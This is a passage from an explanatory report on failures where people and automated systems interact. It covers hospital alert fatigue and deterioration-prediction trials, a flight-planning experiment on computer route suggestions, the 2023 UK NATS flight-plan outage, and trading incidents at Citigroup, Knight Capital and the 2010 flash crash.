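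The pharmacist entered the order and received a correct warning that it exceeded the maximum daily dose. The pharmacist had the authority to act on the warning, but overrode it without making the call to the doctor that hospital policy required. A nurse copied the dose onto the medication record, and the patient received ten times the intended amount and died.

Wachter told UCSF that patients are far safer with computers than without them, but he complains that vendors involve clinicians too little in design. He contrasts this with Boeing, whose engineers sat behind pilots for thousands of hours of testing before releasing a cockpit computer. Similar tests with hospital staff could have shown designers how quickly staff dismiss a warning that looks like all the others.

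### Why most alerts are false

Staff dismiss warnings partly because most warnings are wrong, which can happen even with a good model. Suppose a hospital uses a model to watch 1,000 patients, 20 of whom (2%) will deteriorate. The model flags 80% of the patients who will deteriorate (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of the stable patients (its specificity).

The model flags 16 of the 20 and misses 4. It also flags a tenth of the 980 stable patients, which is 98 people. Staff therefore receive 114 alerts, and 16 of them, or about 14%, are right. This share is the positive predictive value. In general:

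positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In an invented example of 1,000 patients, the alarm goes off for 16 who deteriorate and 98 who don't, so about 14% of alarms are correct. That share depends heavily on how common deterioration is and on where the hospital sets the alarm threshold.

| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right | Patients missed |
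|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% deteriorate, original threshold | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |
| 10% deteriorate, original threshold | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| 2% deteriorate, higher threshold (sensitivity 60%, specificity 97%) | 12 | 29 | 29% | 8 |

An alert that is right 14% of the time can still be useful. A nurse who checked patients at random would find one deteriorating patient in every 50, compared with about one in seven using the alerts. But the hospital benefits only if staff have time to check them. If each check takes 15 minutes, checking all 114 alerts takes 28.5 hours, of which 24.5 go to stable patients. A team with enough staff finds all 16 flagged patients who are deteriorating. A team that can check only 40 alerts, and can't tell which are the most urgent, finds five or six. If the ten hours this takes come from ordinary rounds, the team is also less likely to notice the four patients the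 model missed, and the alerts may do more harm than good.

Who receives the alerts also affects how well staff can judge the model. Suppose the alerts go to 200 bedside nurses with five patients each. Most nurses receive one alert or none, and those who keep receiving them find that about six in seven are false. A nurse could work for weeks without seeing a true one and reasonably conclude that the model is useless. A single team that receives all 114 alerts has to do all the work, but it also sees all 16 true ones, so it has better evidence about when to trust the model.

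PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, cites reports that clinicians override as many as 96% of alerts. It attributes this to alert fatigue, in which staff routinely dismiss alerts because so many seem irrelevant. Even a clinician with perfect judgment would dismiss 86% of the alerts in the example, so a high override rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. But people who dismiss alerts out of habit also dismiss the true ones. If the staff in the example dismissed 96% of alerts at random, they would on average respond to fewer than one of the 16 patients in trouble.

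Adding alerts is a doubtful remedy for missed tasks. PSNet describes a patient admitted with a potentially life-threatening diagnosis who urgently needed antibiotics. The pharmacy dispensed none, and the doctors and nurses did not realise overnight that the patient was going without. PSNet's commentary treats communication within the team as perhaps the most essential protection, since the pharmacist had received the order and the staff at the bedside could have asked about it.

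### An alert that nobody had to answer

A recent trial illustrates these problems on real wards. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed 35,627 admissions to general wards over a year. The AI software, which predicts cardiac arrest, issued high-risk alerts for 2,906 of them. Each alert invited staff to review the patient's treatment but did not require it.

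Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients (48.4%) within 24 hours. The other 1,497 received their usual care. The model had worked as intended in these cases, but the hospital had left the next step to whichever staff had the time and inclination. Control could be lost at this step, although the trial does not show that any particular patient was harmed as a result.

Cardiac arrests were less common among the patients whom staff had reassessed or treated (1.06%, roughly 15 patients) than among the others (2.07%, roughly 31 patients). After adjustment for other differences, the risk was 46% lower (95% confidence interval 12% to 80%). Deaths in hospital were also less common.

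The study's design is too weak to show that answering every alert would have prevented about half of the arrests in the usual-care group. The researchers grouped patients by what staff did after the alert rather than at random, and staff presumably had reasons for reviewing some patients and not others. For example, doctors may leave a dying patient's treatment unchanged because more treatment would not help. A patient whose heart stops an hour after the alert has also had little chance to be reassessed, so early arrests tend to fall into the usual-care group whether or not reviews help.

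Staff might let an alert pass because cardiac arrests on the ward were rare. Even in the usual-care group, about 98% of patients did not have one. A doctor who ignored an alert would rarely see anything terrible happen, and would have little reason to act differently the next time.

### Calling the response team automatically

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, stopped leaving individual wards to decide who should respond to warnings about patients. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 using vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. When a score reaches the highest band, at about 60, the software messages the hospital's rapid response team, critical-care staff who go to deteriorating patients on ordinary wards, on their phones.

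Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes how the group arrived at this arrangement. A committee began validating the model at the group's main hospital in February 2023. It checked how often alerts fired and whether they identified the right patients, then adjusted the system, which was too sensitive. It chose the rapid response team to handle the alerts, rather than the bedside nurse or attending doctor, to avoid delays and extra administrative work. The group tried the alerts at one hospital, then at three more whose teams had different kinds of staff, before introducing them everywhere.

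The model recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient could set off many alerts in a day. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. These rules reduce the number of messages a team has to answer without changing the model's scores.

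Thomas Nahass, a doctor at the group, and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2026. They compared outcomes for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after the change. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The rapid response team was called in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

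The study's comparison cannot prove that the automatic messages helped, because anything else that changed over the same period could have contributed. Pennic therefore overstates the result by writing that the study "proved" their benefit. When the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' risk, the association shrank from 24% lower odds of death in the raw figures to 18%. Adjustment can only account for differences that the hospitals recorded.

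The group of patients counted as high-risk may also have changed. Staff newly trained on deterioration might measure vital signs more often, which could push some less severely ill patients over the threshold. The death rate in the high-risk group would then fall even if nobody's care had improved. Whether this happened is unknown.

A rough calculation also suggests that the extra team visits do not fully explain the lower death rate. The team visited patients in about 12 more stays per 100, and the adjusted result corresponds to about three fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. If the extra visits alone were responsible, more than one in four of them would have had to save a life, which seems too many. Part of the difference could come from the team seeing patients earlier whom it would have seen anyway. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts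 in the record and automatic messages to the team. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

An earlier study of the same model had a stronger design. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above an alert threshold with those just below it. These patients should be almost equally ill, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert and the response to it. An alert started a joint procedure for nurses and doctors. The study covered 9,938 patients, and the intervention reduced the share who needed a rapid response call or intensive care, or had a cardiac arrest, by 10.4 percentage points. The result applies most directly to patients near the threshold, not to the sickest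 ones.

In that study, a call to the rapid response team counted as a bad outcome that earlier care on the ward should prevent, whereas in New Jersey more calls were part of the treatment. Both hospitals could be right, since one relied on its ward staff and the other on a specialist team. Whether an alert is working therefore can't be judged from the number of calls alone.

Sending alerts straight to a specialist team does not always help. *Real-Time Alerts on Patient Deterioration Do Not Improve Patient Care*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a trial in eight units of Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, where real-time alerts also went to a rapid response team. The rate of transfer to intensive care was 17.8% with the alerts and 18.2% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model, the patients and the training all differed from those in New Jersey,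 so the two results do not contradict each other. To isolate the effect of routing, a hospital would have to send the same model's alerts to the response team on some randomly chosen wards and to the bedside nurses on the others.

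## What has gone wrong in flight planning and dispatch?

A randomised experiment in flight planning examined how people use the same computer's advice when they receive it in different ways. An airline's dispatchers work on the ground, where they plan each flight's route, altitude and fuel. They then follow the flight and the weather ahead of it, often for 10 to 20 aircraft at once. In the United States, the dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for the flight's safety. Plans often change in the air because storms move, airports close or passengers fall ill, and the crew, the dispatcher and air traffic control all help work out a new route.

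### Three versions of one tool

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to re-route flights around storms. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. They used software that displayed the weather on a map and calculated the time and fuel any route would take. The software used conventional optimisation, not machine learning.

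The researchers randomly gave each pilot one of three versions. Ten pilots could only sketch routes by clicking on waypoints (the named points that define a route), while the computer filled in the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The remaining ten had both tools, and the computer also displayed its own route at the start of each case. All 30 pilots worked on the same four cases.

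| What the pilots did | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's route, which was reasonable | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 2: took a slower route into headwinds | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Case 3: took the computer's route, which was poor | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
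| Case 4: took the northern route, which the computer favoured | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The computer's advice was most useful in Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, with a line of storms in the way. The storms looked smaller to the south, but the winds were much better to the north. Four of the pilots who had to sketch their own routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map. The pilots who could request a route were even less likely to open it (three of the ten did), but nearly all of them went north because the computer had already accounted for the wind.

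Case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed so that the computer would suggest a poor route. Thunderstorms covered a large area, and some were too high to fly over. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are hard to predict, and these two could have grown and merged, so a western route was safer. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically given the eastern route chose it, compared with one of the ten who could only sketch routes.

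### Why the pilots took the poor route

Layton and colleagues reject the obvious explanation, pilots' "overreliance" on the computer, as too shallow, and the table shows one reason. In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions also worked out a route in another direction, more than in either of the other groups, so they were not just accepting the first answer they saw.

Several of them sketched or requested the western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They noticed no other plausible route, so they returned to the computer's. They did not consider what would happen on the eastern route if the forecast was wrong. One pilot who did this said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had just chosen.

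Case 1, a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, gives the clearest evidence about what the pilots looked at. All 30 went north of the storm, but six of the ten who could only sketch stayed farther from it than the computer's route did. The pilots who could only sketch had to zoom in on the map to choose each leg, and at one waypoint they could see that turning towards the destination would take them close to the forecast storm. Several then wondered aloud whether the storm might move. Most pilots in the other two groups looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. They had the same weather data, but nothing in the task led them to examine it where the route passed near the storm.

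This explanation is more useful than "overreliance" because an engineer can act on it. Telling pilots to trust the computer less would not have made them zoom in. The label partly fits Case 3, though. Pilots who rejected one route because of turbulence but accepted the suggested route between two severe storms judged the alternative more strictly than the suggestion. Automation bias describes that pattern reasonably well, but it doesn't explain what in the tool produced it.

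Making people do more of the work does not reliably fix the problem either. One pilot who could only sketch routes chose the same poor eastern route by himself. He compared each leg with the nearest alternatives but never compared east with west. Working leg by leg had drawn attention to a danger in Case 1, but here it led him to miss the better route. Another pilot in that group flew around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Smith and McCoy (1991), in *Enroute Flight Planning*, had already argued that "keep the person in the loop" is too vague to guide a designer, since both people and computers make mistakes.

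Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. This might prompt the pilot to look more closely at the weather. The computer could also warn about any route that passes too near a developing storm. The experiment tested neither idea, and the researchers caution that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one.

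### How much the experiment shows

The Case 3 result is weak evidence on its own because each group had only ten pilots. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, shows that a gap at least as wide as one against four would occur about 30% of the time if the two designs made no difference. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes the same result more dramatically, saying that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The differences in Cases 1 and 2 were statistically significant, so we can be fairly confident that the design changed what pilots chose, but much less confident about how often it leads them into danger.

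The counts also changed during the project. In a progress report written after 27 pilots had taken part, Smith and McCoy recorded that none of the nine who could request a route had made the bad choice in Case 3. The final figure was three of ten, and the one extra pilot cannot account for the difference. The earlier count may have included only pilots who later called their own choice poor, whereas the 1994 paper counts everyone who took the eastern route. The figure for automatic suggestions was four of ten in both counts.

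The researchers also chose Case 3 because they knew the computer would get it wrong, so 40% is not an estimate for ordinary flights. In Case 4, where there was a single storm near Dallas, it made no clear difference which version of the tool pilots used. Some pilots went north to save about 2% of the fuel and others went south to stay clear of the storm, and both choices were acceptable.

Each pilot worked alone, without the dispatcher who would normally share the decision. The researchers then ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers and reported it in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, draws on both groups. He concludes that a suggestion has a significant effect when it arrives early in a person's assessment, because it influences how the person sees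 the situation as well as which options look good. A poor suggestion can strongly influence the person to make a poor decision. A captain and a dispatcher who share responsibility for a flight may therefore both fail to look at the same storm if they start from the same computer route.

### One flight plan stops the system

On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, a single valid flight plan caused the system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic controllers to stop working. The system was ordinary software without machine learning, run by NATS, the company that controls most of the UK's airspace. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct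 result.

The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, included a waypoint at Devil's Lake, North Dakota, with the code DVL. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, converted the plan to a standard format and added more waypoints, as it normally does. One of these was Deauville in France, which also has the code DVL. Duplicate codes are a known problem in aviation, and more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another.

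NATS's software then had to find the part of the route that crossed the UK. It found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and began looking for an exit point that was also in the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol had added the first two candidates, so the software correctly skipped them. The next candidate was Deauville, whose code is DVL. The software searched the original plan for DVL, found Devil's Lake, which has the same code, and accepted it. This placed the exit from UK airspace before the entry.

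The software shut down, as designed, rather than send controllers a route that made no sense. A backup system took over, received the same plan and shut down too, leaving both systems out of action within 20 seconds. Because the two systems ran identical software, their separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms protected against a power cut but not against an error in the code. The agreement between TUI's weights and its passenger numbers was misleading for the same reason.

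Staff could still enter plans by hand, but only at about 60 an hour, compared with the usual rate of about 800 in a busy period. Controllers also had four hours of stored flight data, though it became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes and times. NATS protected safety by limiting how many flights could enter UK airspace, first to 360 an hour and eventually to 30.

### Six hours to move one message

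Restarting automatic processing took almost six hours. NATS had engineers on site around the clock, but each covered 50 to 60 systems and had only general knowledge of this one. The next levels of support were a specialist on call at home, then a design expert who was not on call, and finally the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | The main system and the backup shut down |
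| 08:59 | An on-site engineer tries restarting the software |
| 09:06 | The team first contacts the specialist at home |
| 10:12 | The specialist agrees to come in |
| 11:00 | Limits on flights take effect |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 11:53 | The team contacts the design expert |
| 12:32 | The stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | The design expert speaks to the supplier |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |

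Restarting the system could not work. Flight plans reached it through a separate message switch, which kept each message until the system confirmed that it had finished processing it. The system shut down before it could confirm the Paris plan, so the switch sent the plan again every time the engineers restored the connection. The engineers had set the switch to hold new messages in a "pause" queue, but the Paris plan was in a different queue, for pending messages. NATS found that the teams investigating the fault did not know this queue held any messages.

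NATS's engineers knew each system well but understood less about how the two worked together. Frequentis Comsoft, which had designed both, estimates that it found the solution within half an hour of the first call. The solution was to move the plan to the other queue and let the rest of the messages through.

The specialist was at home because NATS based its rosters mainly on planned engineering work, and it had scheduled no maintenance for the holiday. Airlines and airports told the review that the holiday was one of their busiest days of the year, and NATS replied that every summer day is very busy. The specialist took an hour and a half to reach the site to perform a full restart, which could not be done remotely.

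NATS estimated that keeping such specialists on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The Civil Aviation Authority's review panel suggested more cover in the busier summer months instead. The specialist's full restart also failed, so having a specialist on site would have helped mainly by getting the problem to the supplier sooner. A rule about when to call the supplier would be much cheaper, and NATS recommended one in its investigation. The repair took 1 hour 48 minutes from the first call to the supplier. If a call at 9:00 had led to an equally quick repair, the system would have resumed shortly before the flight limits began. That timing is optimistic, because the engineers' earlier work had helped the supplier rule out several causes.

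NATS commends its staff for following the escalation procedures, and the panel agrees that they did. Under those procedures, staff brought in the design expert after more than three hours and the supplier after more than four. Managers and engineers made decisions jointly, with nobody in overall charge, and NATS accepts that one person overseeing the whole response might have escalated it faster. Staff also disagreed about how long the four hours of stored data would protect them. Some expected to limit flights only towards the end of that period, but those running air traffic control knew they would have to do so much earlier.

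Airlines and airports had even less information. Eurocontrol announced the limits at 10:45, more than two hours after the shutdown, and one group of regional airports learned of the problem from BBC News. Airlines said that an earlier warning, even of a fault that engineers might soon repair, would have let them prepare. NATS was concerned that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented. The panel agreed with the airlines and recommended that the industry regularly rehearse major incidents together.

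### A defect or a design fault?

The failure began with a software defect. NATS's design document covered duplicate waypoints, but the programmers missed that part of the logic in the code. If they had included it, the software would have processed the Paris plan normally. NATS did not test for this situation because it required six conditions to occur together, and testing every possible combination was impractical.

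The defect prevented the system from processing one plan. The system stopped processing all the others because it had no way to set aside a plan it could not handle and continue with the next. NATS told the panel that shutting down and raising an alarm was the safest response, because the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, and the error prevented it from passing the plan to staff for manual handling. The panel held that the design should still have included some means of quarantining the plan. Frequentis Comsoft conceded that, with hindsight, the backup should never have received data that had already shut down the main system.

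New evidence in July 2024 made NATS's defence harder to accept, because it showed that an earlier version of the software could set aside a bad plan. Tests showed that the original 2018 version also lacked the logic for duplicate waypoints, but had a separate check that would have identified the route as invalid. The software would then have sent the plan to staff and processed the rest. Frequentis Comsoft rewrote much of the software in 2021 to accommodate a change in Scottish airspace, and the final version omitted this check, which NATS did not know it had.

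The discovery also weakens NATS's evidence that the problem was rare. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without a similar incident, but only the plans since 2021 had gone through the code that failed.

This was a mixed case by the test for a workflow harm. Correct code would have prevented the shutdown, but so would a way to quarantine the flight plan, even with the defect still present. The defect explains why one flight plan needed manual attention. The system's design turned that into a national shutdown, and the arrangements for getting help made it last for hours.

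The regulator had not audited either version of the software because it judged that neither was likely to create a significant safety risk. It was right about safety, since the system did fail safely, but it was not looking for the risk of a large disruption, which is also a harm. The panel recommended giving more weight to the effect on airspace capacity when choosing systems to audit.

### AI route suggestions today

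Some dispatchers now receive route suggestions from AI. Alaska Airlines uses Flyways, a program that learns from past flights and suggests new routes as fresh data arrive. Time reported that the airline was extending it to all its flights after a trial, and that the savings in fuel and flight time could be worth millions of dollars. According to Aerospace America, the program often suggests routes that dispatchers might not have considered, because people tend to stick with familiar ones. The pilots in Case 2 who missed the better winds to the north would have benefited from that kind of help.

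Dispatchers reportedly accepted 32% of the program's suggestions in the 2020 trial, but that rate alone cannot show whether they examined each one critically. In Layton and colleagues' experiment, the pilots with automatic suggestions accepted a reasonable route nine times out of ten in Case 1 and a poor one four times out of ten in Case 3. They made the more serious mistakes in Case 3, although an airline that saw only the two rates might take the lower one as a sign of healthy scepticism. To judge its dispatchers' decisions, an airline would need to know how many of the accepted routes were poor and how many of the rejected ones were good.

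Aerospace America also reports that Flyways learns from whether dispatchers accept its suggestions, and prompts them for a reason when they reject one. If accepting requires no explanation, a busy dispatcher has a small incentive to accept. If a dispatcher accepts a route without looking closely at the weather, the program could also learn to treat that route as a good one. The airline could reduce both problems by asking for a reason after a sample of acceptances, and by comparing those routes with the weather the aircraft met.

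## What has gone wrong in finance?

Dismissing a computer's warning can take as little effort as accepting its advice. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London dismissed several hundred warnings with one click, and the bank then sold US$1.4 billion of shares by mistake. The software did not use machine learning. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the bank. Their findings, each published as a *Final Notice* (2024), are the main accounts of the incident.

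### Fifty-eight million of the wrong thing

The trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, to offset part of a client's trade. A tool that could have worked out the contents of the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order by hand. The order screen had one field for a dollar value and another for a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

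The trader did check the total, in a field that multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them. Like the number of children on TUI's load sheet, the total looked right because it came from the same mistake that the check was meant to catch.

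A pop-up then listed 711 messages, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. According to the PRA, 65 of them reported hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft warnings. The most relevant warning, for baskets worth more than $100 million, was at the bottom of the list. It should have given the basket's total value, but it also relied on the missing market data, so it showed only that the value "cannot be found". The missing data had therefore undermined two checks. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings".

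Another box then showed the number of remaining orders and their correct total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Neither regulator explains why, but the click suggests that the long list was not the only problem. The orders then went to an algorithm that sells shares in small pieces over the day. The FCA reports that the algorithm performed as Citigroup expected.

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
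|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets stopped some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders were still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold the shares | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

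About 0.3% of the mistaken order went through, but that was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

### The cause was on their own screen

Two teams could have alerted the trader. The desk that normally watched the bank's own algorithmic orders had staff on leave and handed over at 08:48, a few minutes before the order, to a desk that usually watched clients' orders. At 08:56 the covering desk's monitoring screen received 284 alerts in six seconds about very large orders, but its staff did not escalate them. When the market fell, they answered clients' questions, called other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause, although the alerts on their own system showed that the orders came from a single trader.

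The second team watched for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31 and, after getting no reply, followed up four hours later. The trader had already noticed a strange position at 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade, and had cancelled the order at 09:10 after several attempts.

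Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on baskets above a set total value, which was $4 billion by 2022. The London desk had no such block. The same typing error would have been harmless in New York, so this was mainly a workflow failure. Some components were also poor. If the software had left the value blank instead of using a price of −1, it would not have falsely reassured the trader.

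An earlier Citigroup loss resulted more directly from staff not knowing that two orders were linked. In May 2018, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares to Citigroup from another bank, which required the desk to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The staff who monitored rejections saw the purchase first, split it in two and resubmitted 2 million shares before the closing auction ended. Splitting the order was sensible given what they could see, but they did not see that the exchange had also rejected the sale, and they had not learned from the trader or their software that the two orders belonged together. The unmatched purchase pushed the price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

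### Seven servers out of eight

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had a plainer technical fault, also in ordinary software. On 1 August 2012, about 45 minutes of trading left it with positions that eventually cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out the agency's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

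Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg, so new orders that reached the eighth server activated the old function.

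Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders were filled, and 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

The missed server and the untested code were both component failures. Several missing connections then allowed the fault to become so expensive:

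- Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router.
- Before the market opened, Knight's software sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.
- The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the router. At the average pace that morning, Knight took on that much in about a second.
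- Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for when its engineers should disconnect a faulty system from the market. The router kept trading while they looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which is a common response to a software fault, but this caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

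Knight is a mixed case because a second technician could have caught the missed server, as the SEC points out, and an automatic limit would have contained the damage even if nobody had. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its safeguards the year before, but they mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In an SEC (2013) press release, Daniel Hawke, who headed the agency's market abuse unit, said that firms need to ask this about every component.

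Knight had had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate prices on a live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### A selling program that ignored the price

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, much of the damage came from programs at different firms reacting to one another. US share prices were already falling that afternoon because of the European debt crisis. They then dropped a further 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

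At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used an ordinary algorithm, not machine learning, which aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. For a similar sale in the past, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that did consider price, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

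The company used trading volume to judge how much the market could absorb. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in a minute, for example, the algorithm would try to sell 9,000 in the next. But high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, bought some of the contracts and soon began to sell them, often to one another. If this doubled the volume to 200,000, the algorithm would try to sell 18,000, although nobody new wanted to hold them.

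At the peak of this "hot-potato" trading, according to the staff report, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Meanwhile, the value of offers to buy E-mini contracts had fallen to less than 1% of its level that morning.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

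A second crisis was starting in individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp fall in prices so that people could check whether the data were correct. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together they removed many of the buyers. Some orders to sell met only placeholder offers to buy, which traders had never expected anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51 within four minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

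A pause across a whole market stops buyers and sellers together, whereas a pause at one firm may remove a buyer while the selling continues. That probably explains much of the difference between the two outcomes. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, credits the exchange's five-second pause with the recovery, though it has an interest in that explanation. Regulators introduced coordinated pauses for individual shares in June 2010. The United States also has a market-wide circuit breaker, which did not trigger during the flash crash. It now stops share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. The MWCB Working Group reviewed the halts of March 2020 and concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

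### Was the selling program to blame?

Researchers still disagree about how much the selling program mattered. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini account and found that short-term traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the 75,000 the program was meant to sell. One objection is that the program was too small to matter much, since 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. Like the algorithm's design, this objection mistakenly relies on trading volume, which counts a contract again each time someone resells it and so is a worse comparison than the number of contracts traders were willing to hold.

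They also found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. If so, their programs were part of the problem while behaving normally, not because they malfunctioned. The study supports the official staff report but is not independent of it, because the report relied partly on an early version of the study.

Another objection concerns timing. aiCIO reports that Nanex, a market-data firm, studied Waddell & Reed's own trading records and found that most of the selling came after the crash, as prices rose. This is compatible with the staff report, in which the program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 afterwards. The earlier sales still mattered. From 2:32 to 2:45, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. If the program had not sold its 35,000 and nothing else had changed, that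 gap would have disappeared. But other things would have changed, because some people bought only when prices fell.

US authorities later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", placing sell orders he did not intend to carry out. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reconstructed, to the millisecond, the orders waiting in the market and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They judge it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and find the data consistent with the staff's explanation of a large, badly timed sale in an already nervous market. They add that their simulation of the crash is only one possible explanation.

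Aldrich and colleagues question whether the five-second trading pause ended the 2010 flash crash. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 were arriving later and later as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the reports began to be labeled as late, and prices recovered. Traders may have returned because they could now tell which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and the staff report had concluded that data delays were not the main cause.

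Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* puts more weight on a broken connection between markets. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares it represents, traders buy the E-mini and sell the shares, which brings buyers from one market to the other. The paper gives what it calls suggestive evidence that this trade broke down, leaving the seller dependent on buyers in one market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices on different exchanges diverged just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

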